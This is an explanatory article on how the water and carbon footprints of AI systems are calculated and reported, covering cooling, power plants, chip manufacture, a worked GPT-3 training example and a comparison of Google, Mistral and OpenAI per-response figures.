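# Accounting for AI's water and carbon footprints in responsible-AI and sustainability frameworks

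## What counts as the water and carbon footprint of an AI system?

An AI system runs on servers in a data centre, a building with its own power supply and cooling. Manufacturing and running the servers cause greenhouse gas emissions and consume fresh water. The system's *carbon footprint* is the total of these emissions, expressed as the mass of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming (CO2e, for carbon dioxide equivalent). Its *water footprint* is the amount of fresh water consumed. Companies have calculated carbon footprints under shared rules for about two decades, and AI developers often publish a carbon figure with a new model. They often leave water out, or count only the water that the data centre itself uses. Responsible-AI frameworks, the sets of principles and procedures for keeping the development and use of AI ethical and accountable, therefore have well-developed carbon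 accounting to build on, but only patchy water accounting.

### From a request to a cooling tower

*Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that servers running GPT-3, a language model from 2020, use about 0.004 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to process a request of several hundred words and generate a few paragraphs in reply. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour of server energy covers 250 requests. Other models can need much more or much less, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

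Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, which the operator removes in two stages. First, air or a liquid coolant carries the heat from the chips to a heat exchanger. This stage evaporates no water, even in "liquid-cooled" servers. The second stage moves the heat out of the building and accounts for most of the on-site water use.

Many data centres use a cooling tower for the second stage. Warm water meets a stream of outside air, and some of the water evaporates, carrying off heat. The remaining cooled water flows back to the heat exchanger to absorb more heat. Water accounting uses two basic quantities. *Water withdrawal* is all the water that an operator takes from a source. *Water consumption* is the part that does not return to that source, mostly because it evaporates. If a tower's operator takes 100 litres of good-quality water from the city main, roughly 80 litres evaporate and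 20 go down the drain, so withdrawal is 100 litres and consumption is about 80.

Operators discharge the 20 litres because salts do not evaporate, and the water left in the loop becomes too salty to reuse after some 3 to 10 cycles. A rough mass balance gives the 80 per cent. If the operator lets the salt reach five times its original concentration, one litre in five must leave as waste water to carry out the salt that came in. If poorer water allows only three cycles, the operator must discharge a third of the withdrawal.

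Actual sites vary far more than this. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, gives both withdrawal and consumption figures for 36 facilities. The median facility consumed 74 per cent of the water it withdrew, with a range of 10 to 94 per cent. The low values probably come from sites with air cooling, or with once-through cooling, in which water passes through the system and goes straight back to its source. Operators seldom name their cooling technology, so this is hard to check. If a company publishes its "water use" without saying whether it means withdrawal or consumption, the two figures could differ by anything from six per cent to a factor of ten.

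Some data centres without cooling towers cool with outside air and evaporate water only when the air is hotter than about 29°C or too dry. Others use dry coolers, which use no water on site but usually need more electricity, and therefore more water at the power plant.

*Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) is the number of litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) put the modelled US average for 2023 at about 0.36. At that rate, the 250 requests above would use a little over a third of a litre. A yearly average can hide much higher use at particular sites and in particular seasons. Li and colleagues cite a large commercial data centre in Arizona that evaporated 9 litres per kilowatt-hour in summer.

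Koomey (2026) also points out in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis funded by Amazon Web Services, that some operators base water usage effectiveness (WUE) on the water they consume and others on the water they withdraw. A cooling tower that withdraws one litre per kilowatt-hour and evaporates 80 per cent of it could therefore have a WUE of 0.8 or 1.0. Koomey adds that neither current WUE protocol separates drinking water from reclaimed waste water.

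*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution. The theoretical minimum is 1.0. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates a US average of 1.45 for 2024, but only 1.145 for facilities that serve AI equipment. Averages also depend on how facilities are weighted. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives 1.52 when every surveyed facility counts equally and 1.36 when larger ones count for more.

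### The power plant and the chip factory

Most coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, use steam to drive a turbine and then need water to condense the steam. Some pass large volumes of river water through the plant once and return nearly all of it, warmer. Others have cooling towers, which take in much less water but evaporate a large part of it. Wind turbines and solar panels need little water. For hydropower, analysts usually count the extra evaporation the plant causes but not the water that flows through its turbines.

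Li and colleagues give US averages of about 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. The two numbers come from different studies, so their ratio is only approximate, but it suggests power generation returns more than nine tenths of the water it withdraws. A data centre's cooling tower returns about a fifth, so confusing withdrawal with consumption causes a much larger error for electricity than for cooling.

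The *electricity water intensity* of a grid is the average amount of water consumed to generate one kilowatt-hour, with each power source weighted by how much electricity it supplies. If half the electricity comes from plants that consume 3 litres per kilowatt-hour and half from wind farms that consume almost none, the intensity is about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. *Carbon intensity* is the same kind of average for the mass of CO2e emitted. On a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 causes 480 grams of emissions for each kilowatt-hour used for computing.

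On-site water is usually the smaller part of the total. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies in which a data centre's indirect water consumption is 2.4 to 12 times its direct consumption. Some analysts add the water consumed in generating electricity to the on-site water and call the result *source WUE*, as opposed to the *site WUE* described above. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory considers the combined figure the true measure of a data centre's water use, but warns that the calculation is complex and depends heavily on where the electricity comes from.

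An AI system's water footprint also includes the water used to make its hardware. Chip factories need ultrapure water to process silicon wafers and more water to keep the plants cool, and their waste water can contain toxic chemicals. Recycling often helps only a little. Li and colleagues report average recycling rates of 45 per cent for wafer plants and 27 per cent for semiconductor plants in Singapore. They also note that Apple attributes 99 per cent of its water footprint to its supply chain. Apple mainly makes devices, so that share can't be assumed to hold for a data-centre operator, but it suggests how much a company can miss by counting only the water it uses directly.

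The *embodied footprint* of hardware is the carbon emitted and water used in making and supplying it. Analysts spread this footprint over the hardware's working life and assign each job a share based on how long it uses the machine. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers with specialised chips last five years on average, so a job that fills one server for a month would be assigned one sixtieth of that server's embodied footprint. Under their alternative assumption of four years, the share would be one forty-eighth, which is a quarter more. For water, the shortage of published data from chip makers is a bigger problem than the choice of lifespan. Li and colleagues left embodied water out of their GPT-3 estimate for lack of data.

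### Three scopes for carbon, three for water

Carbon accountants sort these sources into three *scopes*, a scheme from the GHG Protocol. The Protocol is a partnership of businesses, non-governmental organisations and governments, and its standards are the most common basis for company emissions reports. Its *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* divides emissions by who owns or controls the source. Li and colleagues use the same division for water.

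| Scope | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 1: direct | Gases from sources that the company owns or controls, such as backup generators or leaking refrigerant | Water used at the data centre, mainly for cooling (on-site water) |
| 2: purchased energy | Gases from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys | Water used to generate the electricity (off-site water) |
| 3: rest of the value chain | Gases from making and transporting chips, servers and other goods, among other indirect sources | Water used to make chips and servers |

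The scopes for water closely match those for carbon, but the same equipment can matter more in one than in the other. A cooling tower is the main scope 1 item for water, yet it emits almost no greenhouse gas on site. Most of its carbon emissions come from generating the electricity that runs its pumps and fans, and a data centre on the public grid reports these under scope 2.

The scope also depends on who is reporting. Electricity that a data-centre operator reports under scope 2 can fall under scope 3 for an AI developer that rents the machines, depending on the lease and on how the developer defines control. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the data centre's perspective throughout, so scope 1 water always means on-site water.

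Carbon accounting has two methods for purchased electricity. *Location-based accounting* uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. *Market-based accounting* uses the emission rates in the contracts and certificates that the buyer holds. If a data centre draws 100 million kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes a year. If the operator buys wind-power certificates for the whole amount, its market-based emissions are zero, even though the same power plants still supply the grid.

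GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* (2015) requires companies to report both location-based and market-based results wherever contracts for electricity from specific sources are available. The rules for the market-based figure are loose. In an example from GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* (2025), a building in California can match its night-time electricity use with certificates from generators in Texas that ran during the day. The proposed revision would keep both methods, but the market-based one would require hourly matching with generators that could plausibly deliver to the buyer's grid. Water accounting can also follow either method. Li and colleagues use the location-based method and note that companies with large renewable contracts may have lower market-based footprints for both water and carbon.

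### A tonne of carbon dioxide and a litre of water

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, and much of it stays there for centuries. A tonne from a gas plant in Virginia warms the climate as much as a tonne from one in Indonesia, whatever the time of year. Accountants can convert other gases to the same scale. A kilogram of methane, for example, counts as nearly 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide over a hundred years. So a company can add up the emissions from all its sites, and the total measures its contribution to warming.

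Litres of water can also be added up, but the total is a much weaker measure of impact than a carbon total. Evaporated water falls again as rain, but usually somewhere else, and people downstream of the data centre cannot use it in the meantime. How much this affects them depends on the river basin and the season. Taking a litre from a full river in a wet spring may affect nobody, while taking it from a shrinking aquifer in August leaves less for farms and households. Water that a data centre withdraws and later returns can matter as well, because others cannot use it until it is returned.

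Data centres can account for a small share of national water withdrawals and still strain a town's supply. Across the 65 facilities that Cooley and Shimabuku examined, 76 per cent of the water withdrawn was of drinking quality, and municipal systems were the main source. Demand also peaks in hot weather, when cooling needs are highest, while some data centres use no water for cooling in the cooler months. A daily average based on the yearly total therefore understates what the local utility has to deliver on the day of highest demand.

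### A short history

The basic measures predate concern about AI's footprint. Businesses and non-governmental organisations launched the GHG Protocol in 1998. The Green Grid, a data-centre industry group, introduced PUE in 2007. It added WUE four years later, when *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)* (Patterson, Azevedo et al., 2011) described water as an emerging concern in the design, location and operation of data centres.

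Research on the footprint of language models began to grow rapidly in 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the energy use and carbon emissions from training several of them. Developers then began including carbon figures in model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits.

Estimates of AI's water footprint came later than estimates of its carbon footprint. Pengfei Li, Jianyi Yang, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren released their estimates for GPT-3 as a preprint in 2023 and published the journal version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025. Their best-known figure was half a litre of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where the model ran. It included both water used on site and water used to generate the electricity. In the journal version,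 Li and colleagues wrote that model cards routinely reported carbon emissions from electricity but omitted even the water used on site.

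## How are the two footprints of one AI workload calculated?

Both calculations start from the energy that the computing equipment uses for the job. The water account multiplies this energy by litres per kilowatt-hour, and the carbon account multiplies it by kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. A third formula gives the job its share of the hardware's manufacture, in water or carbon:

- Operational water = computing energy × (WUE + PUE × electricity water intensity)
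- Operational carbon = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity
- Embodied footprint = manufacturing total × time used ÷ working life

PUE multiplies only the off-site part of the water formula. WUE is all the water used on site divided by the computing energy alone, so it already includes the water that carries off heat from fans, pumps and power equipment. Multiplying it by PUE would count that overhead twice. Electricity water intensity is litres per kilowatt-hour of any electricity, including what the fans and pumps use, so it applies to the energy of the whole building. Multiplying the computing energy by PUE gives that total. Carbon intensity also applies to any electricity, so the carbon formula includes PUE too.

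The carbon formula has no separate term for on-site emissions. AI accounts leave out greenhouse gases from backup generators and leaking refrigerant because these emissions are usually small compared with those from the electricity supply. If a data centre runs mainly on its own gas turbines, the accountant needs the turbines' carbon intensity instead of the grid's.

### The training of GPT-3

Training sets a model's internal values by running it over a large body of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, so the result is a poor guide to current models, but enough of the inputs are public for an outsider to follow the arithmetic. Li and colleagues started from 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy and used Microsoft's US averages for PUE (1.17) and WUE (0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour), along with a US electricity water intensity of 3.142 litres per kilowatt-hour.

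- On-site water: 1,287,000 kWh × 0.55 = 0.708 million litres
- Off-site water: 1,287,000 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 = 4.731 million litres
- Total: 5.439 million litres

Power plants account for 87 per cent of the total water footprint. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary Data* (2025) gives a national average of 771 pounds of CO2e per megawatt-hour for 2023, or 0.350 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The carbon footprint of the same run is therefore 1,287,000 kWh × 1.17 × 0.350 kg/kWh, or about 527 tonnes of CO2e.

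Both results are about 10 per cent too high, because the 1,287 MWh includes the data centre's overhead as well as computing energy. The figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which used measurements from OpenAI. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each performing 24.6 trillion operations a second, so it lasted about 355 hours, or 14.8 days. Each chip, with its share of the server around it, drew 330 watts, so the computing energy was about 1,170 MWh. Patterson and colleagues then multiplied this by the data centre's PUE of 1.10 to reach 1,287 MWh. Li and colleagues again multiplied by a PUE when calculating off-site water, and applied WUE to building energy instead of computing energy. Starting from 1,170 MWh gives 4.94 million litres and 479 tonnes.

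*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reproduces a table that lists GPT-3's consumption as 1,287 MWh and its emissions before applying power usage effectiveness (PUE) as 502 tonnes. But at the grid intensity in the same row, 502 tonnes corresponds to 1,170 MWh.

The example also mixes years. GPT-3 was trained in 2020, but Microsoft published the average PUE and WUE later, and the EPA's grid figure is for 2023. Patterson and colleagues used the US average available to them, 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and arrived at 552 tonnes. The 479 tonnes is therefore a poor estimate of the run's original emissions, though it does estimate what the same run would emit on a more recent grid.

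### How far the inputs move the result

The table starts from the corrected calculation and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Water (million litres) | Carbon (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 1,170 MWh, PUE 1.17, WUE 0.55, 3.142 L/kWh, 0.350 kg/kWh | 4.94 | 479 |
| PUE of 1.10, the figure for the run itself | 4.69 | 450 |
| WUE of 0.36, the modelled US average | 4.72 | 479 |
| Electricity water intensity of 4.35 L/kWh | 6.60 | 479 |
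| Carbon intensity of 0.384 kg/kWh | 4.94 | 526 |
| Computing energy of 168 MWh, from the chips' peak speed | 0.71 | 69 |

Energy makes the biggest difference, and it changes both footprints by the same factor. The 168 MWh figure comes from *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on a tool for tracking training energy, which estimated GPT-3's energy use before OpenAI's measurements were public. It assumed that each chip ran at its advertised peak of 130 trillion operations a second and drew 250 watts. In practice, the chips ran at less than a fifth of that speed, and power use per chip, including the servers, was a third higher. Together, these errors make the estimate seven times too low.

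Outsiders still have to make such assumptions. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on open-source AI, estimated the emissions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Its developer published 2.79 million GPU-hours (hours of use summed over all the AI chips) but no measured power. They assumed that each chip drew half of its 700-watt maximum and that PUE was 1.1, which gives 1.07 million kilowatt-hours and, on China's average grid, 548 tonnes. When they varied the power, PUE and carbon intensity within plausible limits, the result ranged from 301 to 984 tonnes. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they had to use outside estimates even for the number of chips and the length of the run, and the result ranged from 1,584 to 12,816 tonnes.

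The water intensity of US electricity is the next largest source of disagreement in the GPT-3 example. Li and colleagues chose 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour because its source used the same method for the other countries in their comparison. They note that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has since given 4.35, which raises GPT-3's water footprint by a third. Meta's figure for its data centres worldwide in 2023 is 3.7.

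Published carbon intensities for the US grid are closer together than the water intensities. Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid* (2026), a vendor's listing of official data for 2024, gives 0.341 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) works out at 0.356 for the same year, even though it counts only carbon dioxide. *United States of America*, from the energy think tank Ember, gives a higher figure of 0.384 for 2025, probably because it also counts emissions from extracting fuel and building plants. The highest of these is 13 per cent above the lowest, while the two US water intensities are 38 per cent apart. Quoting both footprints to the same number of digits hides this difference in reliability.

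The EPA's rate is per kilowatt-hour generated, but power lines lose some electricity on the way to the user. According to EIA totals, US plants generated about 5 per cent more electricity in 2024 than users received. A strict account would therefore add about 5 per cent to the carbon footprint, and to the off-site water footprint if the water intensity is also per kilowatt-hour generated.

WUE matters less in this example because on-site water is a small part of the total. But it varies widely between sites, and the electricity industry research institute EPRI (2025) reports values from 0.1 to 9.0 litres per kilowatt-hour. The location of the GPT-3 run is not public, and at 9.0 its on-site water alone would come to 10.5 million litres.

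#### Annual or hourly factors

All the figures above are yearly averages. In its full form, Li and colleagues' formula divides a job into time slots, applies the WUE, PUE and water intensity at that time to the energy used in each slot, and adds up the results. Carbon accounting can work the same way. For a job that draws steady power all year, yearly averages give nearly the same answer. GPT-3's training lasted only about two weeks, so its on-site water use depended on the time of year.

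Mozafari (2026), in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, warns that yearly or country-level carbon factors can misstate emissions by a factor of two to three. He models a university cluster that uses 1,900 kilowatt-hours a month at a PUE of 1.4. At a grid average of 0.25 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, its carbon emissions are 665 kilograms a month. If the university moves jobs to hours when the grid averages 0.17, emissions fall to about 450 kilograms for the same energy use. Cooler nights reduce water use by only about 10 per cent. An account based on yearly averages would show no change in either footprint.

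#### Idle capacity

Servers draw power while they wait for work, so anyone calculating a workload's footprint has to decide whether to count that energy towards the requests the servers later handle. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20 per cent of its rated power. They put average utilisation in 2030 at 80 per cent for servers that train models and 20 per cent for those that answer users.

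Suppose a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle, and its draw rises in a straight line with utilisation to its rated power of 10 kilowatts. At 20 per cent utilisation it averages 3.6 kilowatts. Counting only the energy above idle would give 1.6 kilowatts and miss more than half of the water and carbon. The full 3.6 kilowatts is the better basis for a service, because the operator keeps the server on so that it can answer requests. Assumptions about idle power and utilisation also affect national projections. When Smith and colleagues raised both to 30 per cent for these servers, projected US data-centre electricity use in 2030 rose by 20.6 per cent.

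### Dividing training among a model's uses

A developer trains a model once, and people may then use it billions of times. To calculate the carbon footprint, Patterson and colleagues multiply the number of requests by the energy per request, add the training energy, and multiply the total by the carbon intensity of the electricity. Dividing the result by the number of requests gives the footprint of each request, including its share of the training.

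The share of training energy assigned to each request depends almost entirely on how many requests the model will ever answer. At the 0.004 kilowatt-hours per request that Li and colleagues assume for GPT-3, answering about 290 million requests uses as much energy as training did. If the model answers only that many, training doubles the energy assigned to each request, but if it answers 10 billion, training adds just 3 per cent. Nobody knows the total number of requests until the provider retires the model, so any share published before then is a forecast. Patterson and colleagues quote industry estimates that running models takes up 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning computing. If energy divides the same way, training would add between a ninth and a quarter to the energy of each request.

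Training and use may also take place at different sites, in which case the same carbon intensity can't be used for both. The accountant has to calculate the water and carbon footprints of training with the factors for the training site before dividing them among requests. Training may then make up a larger or smaller share of a request's water footprint than of its carbon footprint.

The footprint of developing a model also includes the many smaller attempts developers make before the final training run. Patterson and colleagues cite one project in which this exploration took about as much computing as the final run. Outsiders find it hard to estimate such work afterwards. In 2019, Strubell and her co-authors calculated the emissions from Google's automated search for a better model design, assuming that Google had tested full-size models. Google had used small stand-ins and efficient data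 centres, and the estimate was 88 times the true figure.

Open models raise a further problem, because other developers adapt them and release the results. If every adapted version reported the original's full training footprint, the same water and carbon would be counted many times. Raza and colleagues propose that each version name its base model and report only the extra computing. They also estimate that the adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3 took 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the original's 7.7 million GPU-hours. Their published inputs don't support this. They cite 146 documented versions at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, or at most 73,000 GPU-hours in total, which is less than 1 per cent of the original. Reaching even half would take at least 7,700 versions at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be that many undocumented versions, but the paper gives no count.

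### The missing figure for chips

The embodied formula is simple to apply to GPT-3 up to the last step. Ten thousand chips running for 14.8 days is 148,000 chip-days. If each chip lasts five years, that equals the full working lives of 81 chips, so the training run would carry the manufacturing footprint of 81 chips and their share of the servers. This version of the formula spreads the footprint over every hour of a chip's life, including idle hours. If chips work only half the time and the full footprint is to be divided among the jobs, each job's share doubles.

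The water calculation fails when 81 has to be multiplied by the litres needed to make one chip, because no public figure exists for those litres. The figure cannot be derived from the Singapore recycling rates or Apple's supply-chain share. To convert a factory's total water use into litres per AI server, an accountant would need the water used per silicon wafer, the number of working chips per wafer, and similar data for memory, circuit boards and packaging.

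Embodied carbon is easier to estimate, because databases and some manufacturers publish factors for hardware. In another of Mozafari's scenarios, a laboratory in Montréal adapts a model on one chip for 12 hours. Electricity there is almost carbon-free, so the job's energy use emits 0.05 kilograms, and its share of the hardware's embodied carbon adds 0.02. Mozafari's calculator has no entry for the water used to make the hardware. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), a review of 75 studies, reported water figures typically leave out both chip manufacture and electricity generation.

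### What it takes to reproduce an account

Some of the inputs come from meters, but that doesn't make them public.

| Input | Origin | Public availability |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | Metered by the developer or operator; estimated by outsiders from GPU-hours | Rare |
| PUE and WUE | Metered by the operator | Yearly averages from some companies |
| Carbon intensity | Calculated from plant emissions and output | Good, by region and often by hour |
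| Electricity water intensity | Estimated from the fuel mix and typical plant values | Published, but estimates disagree |
| Site and dates of the job | Known to the developer and operator | Often secret |
| Water used per chip | Known, if at all, to manufacturers | Almost none |
| Number of requests answered | Counted by the provider | Often secret |

Raza and colleagues checked ten model releases on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website: five base models and five adapted versions. Four releases included GPU-hours, four included carbon emissions, one included energy use, and none included water use. Even data center operators may lack the water data, since *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than a third of them measure water usage effectiveness (WUE).

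Mozafari's minimum list for a reproducible account includes the type and number of chips and the energy used, either metered or estimated from power, utilisation and running time. It also includes PUE and WUE with their source, the grid region and period, whether the carbon factor is hourly or yearly, and the amount of work done. Raza and colleagues ask for much of the same, plus the estimation method and the base model. Neither list names the water intensity of electricity, so a reader who followed Mozafari's list exactly could reproduce GPT-3's carbon footprint but only 13 per cent of its water footprint.

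A complete account would therefore add the water intensity of the electricity, with a source for that figure, and specify whether the water figures are for consumption or withdrawal. For embodied footprints, it should include the hardware's assumed working life and the manufacturing total, or a statement that no total is available. If it includes a share of training, it should give the number of requests the training footprint was divided by. It should also specify where energy was measured, because a reading from the chips leaves out the rest of the server, while a reading from the building already includes the overhead that PUE adds.

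## How large are the footprints, and can the published figures be compared?

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Google each published figures for a single AI response. The water figures range from 0.26 to 45 millilitres (mL), a factor of more than 170. Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's, and OpenAI did not publish one. The models differ, but much of the spread comes from what each company chose to count.

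### Three companies, three boundaries

Google described its method in the most detail. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the servers behind Gemini, the company's AI assistant, in May 2025. They read each machine's power draw at its power supply, included the machines that Google keeps idle for sudden peaks, added the buildings' overhead and divided by the number of prompts. A median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, their host processors and memory 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead 0.02 Wh each. The result fell to 0.10 Wh when the team counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Many laboratory benchmarks have a similarly narrow scope.

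To find the median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They did not rank individual prompts. They preferred this median to a mean because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest. The median is a fair guide to an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would probably understate Gemini's total.

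For water, they multiplied the energy without overhead by a WUE of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour to get 0.26 mL. This includes only fresh water consumed on site, not water used by power plants or chip factories. For carbon, they used a market-based intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour to get 0.023 grams, then added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. The published total is 0.03 grams.

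Mistral, a French developer, drew a much wider boundary. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the study, says in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) that it covers every phase from the manufacture of the hardware onwards. A response of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, from Mistral's assistant Le Chat causes 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumes 45 mL of water. The carbon figure is location-based.

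Mistral calls the result "a first approximation", chiefly because nobody has published a reliable inventory of what goes into making an AI chip. Mistral also left out the energy used per response. Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at Hugging Face, criticized this omission in *Mistral's new "environmental audit" shows how much AI is hurting the planet*, though she called the study a great first step. Without the energy figure, an outsider can't tell how much of the 45 mL is due to the model's electricity use, the water intensity of that electricity or the hardware.

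The company also gave totals of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281 million litres of water for its Large 2 model up to January 2025. It lists these under training, but in the same sentence adds "after 18 months of usage". TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that model development and use made up 85.5 per cent of the emissions and 91 per cent of the water. The remaining 9 per cent or so of the water is presumably mostly for hardware. This is one of the few estimates of embodied water from a developer, though it relies on approximated data for the chips.

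Mistral's figures show about three times as much water per gram of carbon for a Le Chat response as for the model's total footprint. The total of 20,400 tonnes equals the carbon footprint of about 18 billion responses, but the 281 million litres equal the water footprint of only 6 billion. Different grids for training and for serving users could explain this, but Mistral does not name the sites.

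OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a parenthesis in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water. The figures presumably come from the company's own data, but Altman did not define an average query or describe what he had counted. Together they imply 0.95 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for cooling but less than a third of what US power plants consume on average, so the water figure almost certainly excludes the water used to generate the electricity.

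| | Gemini (Google) | Le Chat (Mistral) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, May 2025 | 400-token response | "Average query" |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published | 0.34 Wh |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not published |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.32 mL |
| On-site water | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Off-site water | No | Yes, as part of the LCA | Almost certainly not |
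| Carbon from electricity | Market-based | Location-based | Not applicable |
| Making the hardware | Carbon only | Carbon and water | Unknown |
| Training | No | Only in the model's total | Unknown |

Only Mistral fixed the length of the response. A footprint should be measured per *functional unit*, a defined amount of useful output, and "a prompt" is a poor one because the answer may run to one line or ten pages. Test methods also affect the result, even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues point to two benchmarks of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that imply about 0.3 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. Some benchmarks process one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many at once on the same chips and so uses less energy for each.

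Life cycle assessments of language models are still rare. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) carried out another, for a small model trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. They object that most published estimates focus on operational energy.

### Google's figure on a wider boundary

Google's 0.24 Wh already includes the buildings' overhead, so off-site water is that energy multiplied by the water intensity of electricity. This gives 0.74 mL at the US average that Li and colleagues used, 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and 1.04 mL at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour. Adding the on-site water brings the total for a median prompt to about 1.0 to 1.3 mL, or four to five times the published figure. This correction is rough because Google also runs data centres outside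 the United States.

The carbon figure also changes if it is calculated from Google's location-based intensity, which Elsworth and colleagues give as 345 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2024. At that rate, the electricity for one prompt emits 0.083 grams. Including hardware brings the total to 0.093 grams, nearly three times the published figure.

These corrections close part of the gap with Mistral. Its water figure falls from 173 times Google's to between 35 and 45 times, and its carbon figure from about 35 times to 12 times. The remaining gap must come from differences in response length, model and power grid, and from the embodied water that Google left out. Mistral found that impacts grow roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the choice of model could explain much of the gap, but nobody outside the two companies can work out how much each factor contributes.

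Elsworth and colleagues made the comparison without such corrections. They described Google's 0.26 mL per prompt as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 mL from Mistral and 50 mL from Li and colleagues. Both earlier figures include water used at power plants, which Google's figure excludes, and 50 mL is the top of a range that starts at 10. With power-plant water included, Google's prompt still consumes eight to ten times less than the bottom of that range.

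### The bottle of water

Li and colleagues' estimate that GPT-3 uses half a litre of water for 10 to 50 responses remains the most familiar number in this debate. They assumed 4 Wh per request, so 10 to 50 mL per response implies 2.5 to 12.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, on site and off site together. Those rates are still reasonable, but the energy assumption is out of date. At the 0.24 to 0.34 Wh that Google and OpenAI gave for 2025, the same rates yield 0.6 to 4.3 mL per response, so half a litre would cover roughly 120 to 830 responses.

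Li and colleagues' assumption of 4 Wh was plausible when they made it. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to changes in the models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. The newer models activate only a small part of their network for each request, and Google trained smaller models to imitate larger ones. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model would lower it immediately, even if the larger model were no more efficient than before.

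The 2025 figures are also becoming outdated. In the summer of 2026, Google still cited the May 2025 measurement, noting that it may change with new models and user behaviour and that nobody has independently verified it. All three companies gave figures for ordinary chatbot use but not for agents, which may call a model many times to complete one task.

Other requests can use far more. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a report from the United Nations University's water institute, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimate that current text models use from 0.3 to more than 10 Wh per query, a typical image 2.9 Wh, and a long, high-resolution video clip more than 415 Wh. At 10 Wh per response and Li and colleagues' water rates, half a litre covers only 4 to 20 responses. The half-litre bottle estimate is therefore badly out of date for a short text answer, but about right or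 even too low for the heaviest ones.

### National and global totals

Estimating the total for a whole country or industry doesn't require defining a response, but it still requires deciding what to count. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for the United States is the usual starting point. Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* reports that the laboratory calculated that US data centres directly consumed 17 billion gallons (64 billion litres) of water in 2023 and that their indirect footprint was 12 times as large. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts the indirect footprint at 211 billion gallons (about 800 billion litres).

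According to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici at Harvard estimate that 472 large US data centres account for about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for electricity. Off-site water use is therefore about three times on-site use, rather than twelve times.

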